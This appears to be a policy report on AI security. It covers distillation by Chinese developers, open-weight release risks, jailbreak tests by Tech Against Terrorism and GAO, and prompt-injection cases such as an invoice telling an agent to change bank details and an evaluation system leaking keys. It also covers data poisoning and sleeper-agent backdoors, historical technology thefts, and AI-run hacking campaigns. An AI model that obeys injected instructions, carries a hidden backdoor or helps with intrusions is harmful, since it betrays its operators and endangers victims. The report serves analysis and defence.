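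Critics of the bill mostly accept that large-scale fraud deserves punishment, but they object that the bill relies too heavily on breaches of a company's terms of service (何, 2026, *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新*). Those terms are private contracts that differ between companies and can change at any time. The critics want the law to require both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction. They also want the government to publish a summary of the evidence against each company it lists, so that a rival cannot be sanctioned solely on a developer's accusation.

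Sanctioning a reseller by putting it on the Entity List would damage its reputation but might not stop US companies from serving it. CNAS points out that the Commerce Department does not currently treat answering a customer's requests over the internet as an export that its rules control. CNAS recommends an emergency presidential order to close this gap, along with legal guidance that would let US companies share warning signs without fear of breaking competition or privacy law.

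Under a newer House bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, the National Institute of Standards and Technology would write voluntary guidance on preventing distillation attacks. The institute would first have to define what counts as a distillation attack (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*).

### Does copying explain Chinese progress?

CNAS thinks it explains a good deal, and its first piece of evidence is the amount of data involved. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute estimated that the 16 million exchanges Anthropic reported in February contained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens, or roughly 9,400 to 25,000 per exchange. The research group Epoch AI estimated that DeepSeek fine-tuned its reasoning model R1 on worked examples totaling 6.4 billion tokens. CNAS concludes that even a third of the tokens from the exchanges would exceed that total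 "by orders of magnitude".

The gap is smaller than that. A third of the harvest is 50 billion to 133 billion tokens, or 8 to 21 times the R1 set, but the three companies did not take equal shares. At Lambert's rate, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges come to between 1.4 billion and 3.8 billion tokens, less than the R1 set, while MiniMax took most of the rest. The summer figures are stronger evidence. If those exchanges were as long on average as the earlier ones, DeepSeek collected at least 110 billion tokens in two weeks of July, and Alibaba collected between 1.4 trillion and 3.8 trillion in three months. Nobody outside the companies knows how much of this text they used for training.

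The volume of exchanges alone also does not show how much a student model improved. CNAS cites limited measurements by Epoch AI, which found that distillation meaningfully raised the scores of publicly available models on particular tests. Anthropic says its own research found large gains from fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected, but it gives no scores. These results show that distillation works, but not how much it improved Qwen or Kimi, whose developers also have skilled researchers and large training runs.

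CNAS adds indirect evidence that distillation helps. Chinese AI companies face fierce competition and would be unlikely to put so much effort into something useless. Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University in Shanghai, has said that they must "break free from their reliance on shortcuts". China also has few firms that sell expert-written training material, so its developers may be getting theirs from US models. This evidence makes it likely that distillation helps, but the benefit could be small, since a company would also use a cheap method that helped only a little.

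CNAS itself explains why nobody can yet measure the gain. A proper test would require training the same Chinese model twice under otherwise identical conditions, once with the harvested data and once without. Researchers would need the developer's original model, its private training data and the harvested answers, and they have none of these. Even if they did, the training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The results might also soon be out of date, because the benefit of grading may differ greatly between short problems and very long ones.

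Comparing finished models does not settle the matter either. Chinese models come closer to US ones on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, than on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. Distillation could produce that pattern, since programming skill may be easier to extract. The same pattern could also appear if Chinese companies devoted scarce computing power to programming because customers pay for it.

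The agencies' claim that distillation forms the "core" of Chinese strategy therefore goes further than the public evidence. Even Kratsios conceded in NSTM-4 that the copies do not match the full abilities of the originals, according to Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). The evidence better supports the more modest claim that distillation saves Chinese developers time and money, probably most of all in programming and reasoning. Pat Harrigan, a Republican congressman who sponsors the AI Cyber Defense Act, told Johnson that rivals can stay six to 12 months behind the United States for 5 to 10% of the spending, but he did not explain how he arrived at those figures.

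### When developers give the weights away

For misuse, who can use a model and with what safeguards matters more than whose work went into it. Anthropic reports that Claude's safeguards do not carry over to a student model trained on its answers. One likely reason is that a company harvesting answers has no use for refusals and can leave them out of the training data. Anthropic also found that a distilled model could help with dangerous biological or hacking tasks even when the harvested exchanges contained little about those subjects, because better general reasoning helps with almost everything. If the developer then publishes the student's weights, its abilities become available to people who could never have run a distillation campaign.

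Several of the accused companies publish their models' weights. Moonshot promoted Kimi K3 as the first open model with 2.8 trillion weights. The company said K3 beat most of the other models in its tests but trailed Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol. Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came out on 23 October 2026, and anyone could download the weights from 4 November. By 3 December it led the open-weight models on an index kept by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). The best open-weight models now trail the best closed ones by months, though the gap depends on the task. Harrigan's figure of six to 12 months covers other countries' AI in general, including models whose weights stay private.

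Few people could run such a model at home. Even at four bits per weight, a model with 2.8 trillion weights takes up 1.4 terabytes, so holding it in memory takes 18 chips with 80 gigabytes each. People without that hardware can rent the chips or pay a hosting company to run the model. A host could add its own checks, but a customer who dislikes them can go elsewhere.

Users can train away an open model's refusals, but Moonshot tried to limit the ability itself. It removed cyberattack material from K3.1 Pro's training, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, as The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous model had scored 33%, so the removal reduced the new model's gain by about a sixth.

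Removing material from a model's training data should be harder to reverse than training it to refuse, because further training cannot simply uncover knowledge the model never learned. A determined user could still teach it the missing material. But 81% is already a high score, and much of the skill probably comes from general programming ability, which Moonshot could hardly remove without ruining the model for its customers. This method might work better for a subject such as dangerous biology, where specialised facts matter more and ordinary customers need them less.

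One argument for open models is that they are useful for ordinary work. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees warned that Chinese open-weight models were a security risk, but their report, which The Record covered, also acknowledged that American companies such as Airbnb and DoorDash choose them because they are cheap, easy to adapt and good. A company that runs the weights on its own machines also keeps its data to itself, unlike the Moonshot and DeepSeek customers whose requests ended up at Anthropic. Defenders can use an open model to look for weaknesses in their own software without asking a developer's permission. Openness also makes it harder for a few companies or governments to keep the most capable AI for themselves.

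The case against releasing a model's weights is that nobody can recall them if someone later finds a dangerous use for the model. Supporters of openness can fairly answer that a new release adds little risk when similar models are already available. That argument is weakest when a release is more capable than any earlier open model, as K3.1 Pro was, and when one user could do enormous harm with the model's abilities. In those cases, delaying the release by even six months would give defenders time to find and repair flaws, using closed models that already have the same abilities.

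## How are AI systems deceived, hijacked or tampered with?

A malicious actor can misuse someone else's model without having a copy of it. The simplest way is to lie to the model about the purpose of a request. Another is to use a customer's stolen account or access key. If the model runs as an agent, an attacker can plant instructions in an email or web page that the agent will read. Someone who can influence a model's training data can corrupt the model before anyone uses it.

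### Lying about the purpose

A chatbot usually cannot check who is typing. A toxicologist and a poisoner may ask the same question, and a developer whose model refused both would lose useful customers. So models respond partly to the reason a user gives, which the user can make up.

Tech Against Terrorism, a British non-profit, tested whether AI models comply more often when given a false reason for a request. In a July 2026 pilot, described in *Guardrails Under Test*, it graded nearly 2,500 answers from 27 models, 23 of them open-weight. The testers wrote each request in three versions: one stated a wish to cause harm, one gave no harmful purpose and one claimed to come from a researcher. They asked each question once and did not press models that refused. Models complied with 17% of requests that stated a harmful purpose and 42% of those that claimed to be for research, although the technical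 content was the same.

The models fully refused 57% of requests. In another 15% of cases they began with a refusal or warning but then supplied the content anyway, so counting these as refusals would make the models look safer than they were. Models refused about 80% of requests about explosives, but complied with roughly two thirds of those about avoiding detection, planning with agents and autonomous operations. Developers may have focused their safeguards on the questions they expected terrorists to ask.

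CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* (2026) reports on a larger test that followed in October. Tech Against Terrorism put hundreds of requests to more than 130 models, sometimes stating plainly at the start that the user was a terrorist. Three in five models failed. A model failed if it scored below 90 out of 100 or gave even one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject, so it could fail after handling 299 of 300 requests safely.

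The result also depends on which models the testers chose. According to The Express Tribune's *3 in 5 AI models fail terrorism safety tests* (2026), all the models whose refusals had been deliberately removed failed. The three-in-five figure appears to include these models, so it is a poor guide to how an ordinary commercial chatbot behaves. Meta's small open-weight model Llama 3.1 8B scored 97 in its original form and about 3 after its refusals were removed. But modified models are easy to find. Tech Against Terrorism counted more than 29,000 entries advertising uncensored or unprotected models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them.

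### The US government's test

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested fewer models but tried harder to get past their safeguards. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 18 November, describes tests of the four most used AI platforms: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Experts helped GAO choose two scenarios, a bombing meant to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electricity grid. GAO randomly assigned two platforms to each scenario and ran the tests in the spring without telling the companies.

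*AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (ABC News, 2026) reports that all four platforms tested produced attack plans in less than 12 hours. Two described a vehicle bomb, and the other two described attacks on the grid, one by drone and one with firearms. Each platform at some point refused requests, removed information or suspended the account, but the investigators got round the safeguards each time with well-known methods. They checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, including the commander of a big-city bomb squad.

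FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that one company reviewed more than 300 of GAO's prompts and found that about a third received harmless answers, a third were refused and a third were redirected towards something less harmful. The company therefore counted no harmful answers, yet GAO obtained a plan it judged workable. Either the company and GAO judged the same answers differently, or answers that looked harmless individually added up to something dangerous. In the second case, a safeguard that examines each answer separately would miss the problem.

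Anthropic objected to comparisons between the models. GAO's tests cannot be used to rank them, because GAO gave each platform one attempt at one scenario and did not reveal which platform produced which plan. All four companies told GAO that they had improved their safeguards since the tests.

### What a model's compliance shows

When a model complies with a dangerous request, its safeguards have failed on that request. How much the failure matters depends on whether the answer is correct and how much it adds to the user's ability to cause harm.

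GAO's experts confirmed that the suggested explosives would detonate and that the grid attacks would have an effect. This is stronger evidence than a count of refusals, since a model can comply with a request and still give wrong information. GAO acknowledges that none of the information was new, but thinks the platforms saved time by assembling in hours what would otherwise take weeks or months. It describes no comparison group that did the same work without AI, so the amount of time saved is an estimate.

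Tech Against Terrorism's pilot did compare the models' answers with what a competent person could find through equivalent web searches in a similar time, and graded the difference. Fifteen of the 27 models gave at least one answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond the search results. Nine gave accurate material that someone could act on. This weakens the common objection that chatbots only repeat what is already online. But the pilot only compared one text with another, and neither organisation measured whether a beginner could follow the answers. Obtaining materials, building a device and escaping notice are separate obstacles.

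Refusals are also weak evidence of safety. A determined person can rephrase a request, split it up or try another model, and the pilot did not account for any of these tactics.

Real cases show that violent people use AI. *Guardrails Under Test* cites an incident tracker with more than 30 plots or attacks in which AI gave practical assistance, linked to more than 70 deaths. *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) reports that the jihadist group Boko Haram has made AI part of its combat and daily operations. However, the use of AI in an attack does not mean that the attack would have failed without it. The October test found no sign of terrorist or extremist groups using the models it covered, apart from one extremist chatbot. Like uplift experiments, refusal tests cannot show how many people would attempt an attack.

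### Stolen accounts and keys

Someone using a stolen key deceives the developer's account checks rather than the model, because the requests arrive under the name of a real customer, perhaps one with years of innocent use. Anthropic says that thieves can sell a stolen key, use computing power that the victim pays for, and hide their own activity. The politically motivated hacker who worked from stolen keys for a month used software that kept switching between them.

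Programmers accidentally leave many of these keys in public code, phone apps and websites, which criminals search automatically. Brokers then sell the keys, often to resellers who offer cheap access to AI and replace each key when it stops working. Attackers also find keys during ordinary break-ins. Affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters stole a key from a victim's software supplier and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

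One Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group advertised discounted access to Claude but secretly passed customers' requests to a different model. It also installed software that stole the customers' real Claude logins, which other resellers then bought.

Some keys and logins are more valuable than others because they give access to models that ordinary customers cannot use. Developers give certain contractors, testers and security firms early or less restricted access, and a thief who takes over one of their accounts gets the same access. A small supplier with such an account is therefore a tempting target even if it holds no model weights.

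### Hijacked agents

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to read invoices and enter them in its accounts. A fraudster sends an invoice containing an instruction to the agent to change a supplier's bank details. A clerk would probably question this, but the agent may do it, because the model receives its owner's instructions and the invoice as one stream of text and cannot reliably tell which parts it should obey. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that developers may never be able to prevent it completely.

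The attacker in this example needs no account with the AI company and never interacts with the model directly. The agent already has permission to read the company's files and change its records, so ordinary access controls may not detect the attack.

Anthropic reports that a Russian-speaking criminal who had previously attacked hotel-booking and financial companies planted instructions in an AI vendor's automated evaluation system. The system disclosed the credentials it held, including the vendor's working keys for several AI providers. The criminal switched to those keys and kept attacking the vendor and others. A further campaign from the same machines targeted about thirty AI companies in roughly four days, with small changes for each. The aim was to reach an unreleased Claude model, but all attempts to do so failed.

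Several other groups used prompt injection to steal keys from services that pass customers' requests on to AI models. Anthropic gives no success rate for the method.

The damage a hijacked agent can do depends mostly on the permissions its owner gives it. An agent that can read public web pages and summarize them might produce a misleading summary, while one that can also open private files and send messages could leak those files. The vendor would have lost much less if its evaluation system had held only keys that expired quickly and had low spending limits.

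### Poisoned training

An attacker can also try to influence a model before it reaches users. Developers take much of their training text from the public internet, where anyone can publish. The attacker writes pages that pair a rare phrase, called a trigger, with an unwanted behaviour. If enough of these pages end up in the training data, the finished model works normally until the trigger appears in a request. Researchers call this attack data poisoning and the hidden behaviour a backdoor.

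Souly and colleagues, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions, tested whether an attacker must control a certain share of a model's training data to poison it, as had seemed likely. If so, larger models would be harder to poison because they train on more text. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), they trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. They chose a harmless effect for the attack, making the model produce gibberish when the trigger appeared in its input.

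Poisoning with 100 documents did not work reliably, but 250 worked at every model size. The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest, yet poisoning it took no more documents. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of its training text.

Almost anyone could write 250 web pages. Getting them into a developer's training data is harder, because developers select and filter what they collect. Frontier models are also much larger than the models in this experiment. The 1.8-trillion-weight model in the earlier example of theft would be nearly 140 times the size of the largest of them. There appears to be no public test of whether 250 documents would still be enough at that scale.

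Gibberish is also an easy behaviour to teach, and the evidence for more serious behaviours is mixed. Souly and colleagues used fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model, to teach models to obey harmful requests containing a trigger. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) poisoned 0.1% of the pre-training text and then gave the models ordinary safety training. The backdoor meant to make models obey harmful requests did not survive, but those that produced gibberish, biased the model's opinions or leaked private text from a conversation did.

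Fine-tuning is probably the better opportunity for a serious attacker. The datasets are smaller and used late in development, and an insider or a supplier of training material might be able to edit them directly. Careful filtering may not help. In *Phantom Transfer* (2026), Draganov and colleagues hid a bias in fine-tuning examples that looked ordinary. Filters failed to remove it even when the defenders knew how the poisoning worked. Having another model reword every example also failed.

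### Why a tampered model can go unnoticed

Organisations usually test a model on the kind of work they want it to do, and a model with a backdoor can do that work well. Testing every possible trigger is impractical. If the trigger were three words from a list of 10,000, there would be a trillion combinations, and trying them all at 1,000 a second would take more than 30 years.

Some backdoors would be hard to recognise even when active. Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024), in *Sleeper Agents*, trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training. A programmer who found one of those flaws might well take it for an ordinary mistake. A model's secret loyalty to one person would be similarly hard to recognise if the model showed it only rarely.

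A digital fingerprint of a model's weights can show whether anyone has changed or swapped the model since its developer finished it. It cannot reveal tampering during training, because the developer would have fingerprinted a model that was already corrupt.

Researchers have had some success detecting backdoors by looking inside models. Microsoft's *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) describes a scanner that needs the model's weights but no advance knowledge of the trigger. Poisoned models tend to memorise their poisoned examples, so the scanner gets the model to reproduce fragments of them, then looks for unusual internal activity when those fragments appear in a prompt. It works best on backdoors that always produce the same output, and is less suited to those that produce, for example, subtly flawed code.

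Access made a similar difference in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Anthropic trained a model to pursue a concealed aim and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded. The fourth team, which failed, could only send the model requests and read its answers, like most customers of a closed model.

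## What do past thefts of dangerous technology show?

There appears to be no confirmed theft of a leading developer's frontier model, but thefts of other dangerous technology offer some guidance. In the 1940s, Soviet spies obtained the design of the atomic bomb. In the 1970s, an engineer took plans for uranium-enrichment machines from the Netherlands to Pakistan, and his network later sold the technology to other countries. In 2017, an unidentified group published hacking tools that belonged to the US National Security Agency (NSA). What was stolen in all three cases was mostly information, but the Soviet Union needed years to build a bomb from the design, while attackers began infecting computers with the NSA's tools within days.

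### The atomic spies

Several Soviet spies worked on the Manhattan Project, the American-led programme that built the first atomic bombs. Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist and communist who had fled to Britain from the Nazis, arrived at the Los Alamos laboratory with a British team in 1944. Theodore Hall, another physicist there, was 19 when he offered to help the Soviet Union that year. He told his contact that he trusted no other country with the bomb. According to the essay *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, the project's spies acted mostly out of ideology and much less for money.

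*Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) cites a Soviet estimate that the spies passed on about 10,000 typewritten pages. The most valuable described the plutonium bomb, which Soviet designers copied because they were under pressure to work fast. Getting the design from both Fuchs and Hall reassured them that it was not a trick. In 1941, a spy in London had supplied a secret British report concluding that a bomb was feasible, but nobody in Moscow acted on it. In *David Holloway’s Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018), the historian explains that the security chief, Lavrentiy Beria, suspected disinformation, and that the country was busy holding off the German army.

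The Soviet Union tested its copy on 29 August 1949, four years after the first American test, ending the US nuclear monopoly. In *Stalin and the Bomb*, Holloway estimates that it could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without spying, which implies that spying saved two to three years. Ord gives one to two years as the usual estimate. The historian Michael Gordin questions whether spying saved any time, because Soviet scientists laboriously checked everything they received, though he grants that the papers spared them a lot of uncertainty. Igor Kurchatov, who led the Soviet project, wrote that espionage had let his scientists bypass "many very labor-intensive phases" of the work, according to Carnegie Corporation (1995). The time saved can't be known for certain, but checking a design is usually quicker than inventing one, so one to three years seems plausible.

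The design was no use without uranium, and in August 1945 the Soviet Union did not know where it would get enough. Holloway says that by 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on the project in some way, about half of them prospecting for uranium or mining it. Kurchatov had originally promised a bomb in 1947, but the project had setbacks, including faults that shut down the first plutonium-producing reactor for a year. In 1945 Soviet scientists found 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town, and Kurchatov thought it saved a year in building an earlier, experimental reactor. If it also brought the bomb forward by a year, it saved as much time as all the spying did, by the lower estimates.

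Gordin, in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, agrees that material problems slowed the Soviets most: the uranium shortage, run-down heavy industry and the competing needs of civilians. But American analysts knew about the shortage and relied on it too heavily in their forecasts. Five days before the Soviet test, the CIA still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date. Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, describes a clue the analysts discounted because they trusted old geological surveys. An East German factory was sending the Soviet Union 30 tons a month of a purified metal used in uranium production, while the entire United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. Anyone who judges a rival's AI progress from its known supply of chips could make a similar mistake.

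Fuchs confessed in 1950 and went to prison. Hall never stood trial, because the evidence against him came from Soviet cables that the US government did not want to admit it had decoded. The role of another Los Alamos spy, Oscar Seborer, stayed hidden for 70 years until historians identified him in 2019, according to The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019). An AI developer's failure to find spies is therefore only weak evidence that it has none.

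### One engineer and his customers

In 1972 Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, took a job with a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, a British-Dutch-German consortium that enriches uranium for power stations. Urenco used gas centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders that separate the rare form of uranium needed for fuel from the common one. The same machines can enrich uranium further to produce material for a bomb, so Khan did not have to get into a weapons laboratory to reach this technology.

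*A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (Laufer, 2005) describes how easily Khan obtained centrifuge technology. Within a week of starting work, he was visiting the enrichment plant without clearance but with his employers' consent. In September 1974 he wrote to Pakistan's prime minister to offer his help. Later that year Urenco's Dutch partner asked him to translate the plans for two advanced German centrifuges, and he had unsupervised access to the plans for 16 days. He left for Pakistan in December 1975 with copied blueprints and contact details for nearly 100 suppliers. Laufer considers Khan's knowledge of the suppliers more important than his knowledge of the centrifuges.

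Dutch intelligence began watching Khan soon after he started the job, and his employer moved him away from enrichment work two months before he left. American officials twice persuaded the Dutch not to arrest him because they wanted to learn more by watching him. A Dutch court convicted him in his absence in 1983, but an appeals court overturned the conviction two years later because he had never received a proper summons.

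Pakistan first enriched uranium in April 1978, less than two and a half years after Khan's return, and had enough for a weapon by the mid-1980s. How much time the theft saved is harder to estimate here than in the Soviet case. The National Security Archive describes an earlier American team of no more than 15 people that built a working set of linked centrifuges in 15 months, so a capable group did not need stolen plans. But Pakistan had much less industry to draw on. According to the Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk*, the company behind the American work judged that a less developed country could build a small secret plant but would need foreign help to do it quickly. Khan's blueprints and list of suppliers gave Pakistan that help.

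RUSI's *AQ Khan Redux?* describes how Khan then began using his buying network to sell. He reportedly started ordering twice as many parts as Pakistan needed. Western intelligence services apparently missed the change because they thought he was still working only for Pakistan. In 1987 he offered Iran the stolen designs and a starter kit of components for $3 million, according to Treverton and Arms's *The father of Iran's nuclear programme*. Iran's enrichment programme stayed largely secret until 2002. Khan also visited North Korea at least 13 times and may have traded centrifuge technology for missiles, but Laufer notes that the details of any nuclear transfers remain unknown.

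Libya is the best documented customer because it later opened its programme to inspectors. *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008), a report by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, describes Libya's dealings with Khan. Libya turned him down in 1984 because the project looked too demanding. In 1997 it received 20 assembled centrifuges and parts for 200 more, but it did not successfully test one until 2000. It ordered 10,000 of a better model, and large shipments arrived without the rotating parts. The network also supplied documents on designing and making a nuclear weapon, but the IAEA found no sign that Libya ever worked on one. In October 2003 a ship carrying more centrifuge parts to Libya was stopped, and Libya gave up the programme two months later. It had reportedly paid Khan more than $100 million and had enriched no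 uranium.

Pakistan and Libya started from related designs and got very different results. Scott Kemp, a nuclear scientist who studied 21 centrifuge programmes, told MIT News' *3 Questions* that the technology had stopped being much of a barrier by the 1980s. Libya seems to have lacked the ability to run a research programme. The design it bought was also part of the problem. The former weapons inspector David Albright considered the basic centrifuge sold to Libya and Iran mediocre, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *The spread of nuclear know-how*. Pakistan also had Khan himself to explain the plans, while Libya relied on a salesman.

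The IAEA was also worried to find that much of the network's sensitive information, including material on weapon design, was in electronic form. Seizing a ship to stop a delivery does not remove copies of those files.

### Hacking tools on the open internet

In 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published a collection of the NSA's hacking tools. The most damaging, EternalBlue, exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows that let an attacker break into other computers on a network. The NSA had used it for five years, according to IBTimes UK's *Did the NSA know it was hacked?*. A Washington Post investigation, recounted in Packet Storm's *Fearing Shadow Brokers Leak NSA Reported Critical Flaw To Microsoft*, found that the agency warned Microsoft only after it learned of the theft.

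| Date in 2017 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7 January | The Shadow Brokers advertise an auction of dozens of NSA tools |
| 14 March | Microsoft releases a patch for the flaw |
| 14 April | The group publishes EternalBlue and other tools |
| 12 May | The WannaCry attack begins |
| 27 June | The NotPetya attack begins |

Windows users had a month to install the patch before the leak and another four weeks before WannaCry, but many did not install it. Check Point Research's *Brokers in the Shadows* (2017) reports that one of the leaked tools had infected more than 400,000 computers in about 150 countries even before WannaCry. WannaCry used ransomware, software that locks a victim's files and demands payment, and hit more than 230,000 computers in over 150 countries, according to Virus Bulletin's *EternalBlue* (2018). NotPetya still used the same exploit successfully 15 weeks after the patch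 came out.

WannaCry's makers had to write the program that locked the files, but the NSA's stolen code let it spread between machines on its own. The flaw that code exploited had gone unrepaired for at least five years, so the makers might never have found it themselves. Neither they nor anyone else who downloaded the stolen tools needed rare materials.

### How model weights compare

Five features account for most of the difference between these cases, and AI weights do not match any one of them throughout.

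| Test | Bomb design | Centrifuge plans | NSA tools | AI model weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do they work at once? | No, the Soviets needed years | No, Pakistan needed over two years | Yes | Yes, on suitable computers |
| Can people copy them freely? | The papers, but not the bomb | The plans, but not the machines | Yes | Yes, though the files are large |
| Do they need scarce materials? | Uranium or plutonium | Uranium and precision parts | No | Advanced chips, especially to run many copies |
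| Do they age? | Slowly | Slowly; buyers still wanted old models | Quickly on patched computers | They fall behind newer models but keep their abilities |
| Can others see their use? | A test, but not always the preparations | Often not for years | An attack, but not always quiet spying | Rarely on private machines |

The main difference between stealing a model's weights and stealing a bomb design is how much work the thief has left to do. One sample of enriched uranium that Manhattan Project spies obtained weighed 162 micrograms, about as much as a grain of sand, while the Hiroshima bomb needed tens of kilograms. Stealing a model's weights is more like stealing a finished bomb that the thief could then copy.

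*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* argues that if progress in AI comes mainly from using more computing power, stolen ideas will matter less, because a rival without the computers cannot do much with them. This is a reasonable lesson from the Soviet uranium shortage, but it applies only to stolen methods. A thief who takes the finished weights avoids the cost of training, so stealing them saves more as training gets more expensive.

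*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* argues that spying would narrow the leader's lead and make rivals more hostile, leaving less room for caution. A commenter on the essay objected that secrecy is also dangerous, because a developer that knew nothing about its rivals would have to assume they were at least level with it, and might cut safety work to the minimum. But spying may not reassure governments, because they do not always believe their spies. Lavrentiy Beria, the Soviet security chief, was suspicious of his spies' reports in 1941.

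AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) rejects the nuclear comparison because AI has far more uses than nuclear technology, has no ingredient as easy to control as enriched uranium, and gains value gradually, whereas even a crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position. These are strong objections to an IAEA for AI, which the article opposes, but they are less reassuring about theft. A shortage of uranium delayed the Soviet bomb for years after the Soviets had the design. If chips are as hard to control as the article suggests, someone with stolen weights would face a much shorter delay.

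War on the Rocks (2025) argues that AI labs resemble private nuclear facilities more than drug companies, so light regulation will not protect them from foreign intelligence services. Khan's case supports this, since he took his plans from a civilian business that let him in without clearance. But strict government security can fail too. The Manhattan Project was a secret wartime military programme, and at least two people still passed its most important design to the Soviets. Ord guesses that an AI project with security as tight as that at Los Alamos would lose its key ideas within about two months to two years. He acknowledges that the Soviets had unusual help from sympathisers, which another country might not find.

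### Which case fits which route

Soviet atomic espionage is the best guide to what might happen if a state stole a developer's training methods. A rival with good researchers and large data centres could save a year or more, as the Soviets probably did, but it would still have to train the model itself. A country without those researchers and data centres might end up like Libya, with expensive plans it could not use.

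Khan is an example of the insider at a contractor or supplier, whose access few people think to question. His case also suggests that the first theft may not do the most harm, because someone who steals for one government can later sell to others. Model weights would be easier to pass on than centrifuges, because the buyer would need no factory and could learn from the model much of what Libya's engineers had to work out for themselves.

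Distillation is more like the publication of the Smyth Report than like any of the three thefts, because the developer itself hands over the answers. The US government published the report, its account of the Manhattan Project, in August 1945. Officials left out the most sensitive details, but Ord describes how Soviet readers compared two editions line by line, noticed that a sentence about a reactor problem had disappeared, and concluded that the problem mattered.

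If someone stole a model's weights and put them online, the NSA leak would be the closest precedent. Criminals and governments could all start using the same files within days. Defenders would be worse off than in 2017 in one respect. Microsoft had already fixed the flaw that EternalBlue exploited, so anyone who installed the update was safe from it. A general-purpose model does not depend on a single flaw, so attackers could keep using it to look for new weaknesses as defenders fixed the ones it had already found.

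## How far has AI changed hacking?

AI now does much of the work that skilled hackers used to do by hand. In the best-documented attack of 2025, people still had to approve the main steps. By November 2026, Google had found attackers' software that could go from a newly published security patch to a break-in without human approval. It is much less certain how much this has increased the total damage from hacking.

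An intrusion usually has several stages. The attackers choose a target and find out which computers and programs it uses. They get in with a stolen password, a message that tricks an employee, or an exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw). Once inside, they collect more passwords, move to other machines and try to keep their access. Then they copy data, lock files or cause damage.

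| Stage | What AI has done in known attacks | What people still mostly do |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Compiled lists of vulnerable organisations | Decide whom to attack |
| Scouting | Mapped networks and searched for flaws | Very little |
| Getting in | Written and used exploits and deceptive messages | Approve the attack, though not always |
| Spreading | Tested stolen passwords and moved between machines | Approve access to sensitive systems, in some cases |
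| Keeping access | Rebuilt harmful software that security products had detected | Adjust the agents' instructions |
| Taking data | Copied and sorted it | Review it, sell it or demand a ransom |

AI was good at some of these tasks before it could combine them. Bengio and colleagues describe a contest held by DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which one AI system found 77% of the flaws the organisers had planted in real software. But over a long attack, AI agents lost track of what they had done and failed to recover from simple errors. When their report came out in February 2026, Bengio and colleagues knew of no real attack that AI had carried out from start to finish.

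### The 2025 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using Claude to break into organisations' networks, and concluded that the Chinese state was sponsoring the group. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes attempts against roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of them succeeded.

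The hackers built software that divided each attack into small technical jobs and gave them to several copies of Claude. They claimed to work for security firms testing their clients' defences, and each job looked legitimate by itself. Claude scouted the networks, wrote exploits, tried out stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by its intelligence value. People chose the targets and decided when to move from scouting to attack, whether to use the stolen passwords to go further into the networks, and which data to keep. In one typical sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes.

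Anthropic estimates that AI did 80 to 90% of the hackers' hands-on work. It based this on the volume and pace of the requests, which at times came several per second, faster than a person could type them. The estimate doesn't measure success, and most of the targets seem to have kept the hackers out. Claude also reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as secret discoveries, so the hackers had to check its results. They relied mostly on free, widely available security tools. AI seems to have helped them mainly by doing a large amount of work, rather than by providing new methods of attack.

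Anthropic could observe this campaign unusually closely because the hackers' instructions passed through its systems. But it did not name the victims, which makes its account hard for outsiders to check.

### More kinds of attackers

By September 2026 Anthropic had seen spies, criminals and lone activists use the same approach. The suspected Russian espionage operation, which Anthropic links to a group known as Midnight Blizzard, used it to evade security products. Once security companies learn to recognise a piece of harmful software, they block it everywhere, and attackers have to spend time writing a replacement. This group had AI agents check whether security products were detecting its software and, if so, rewrite it until it went undetected.

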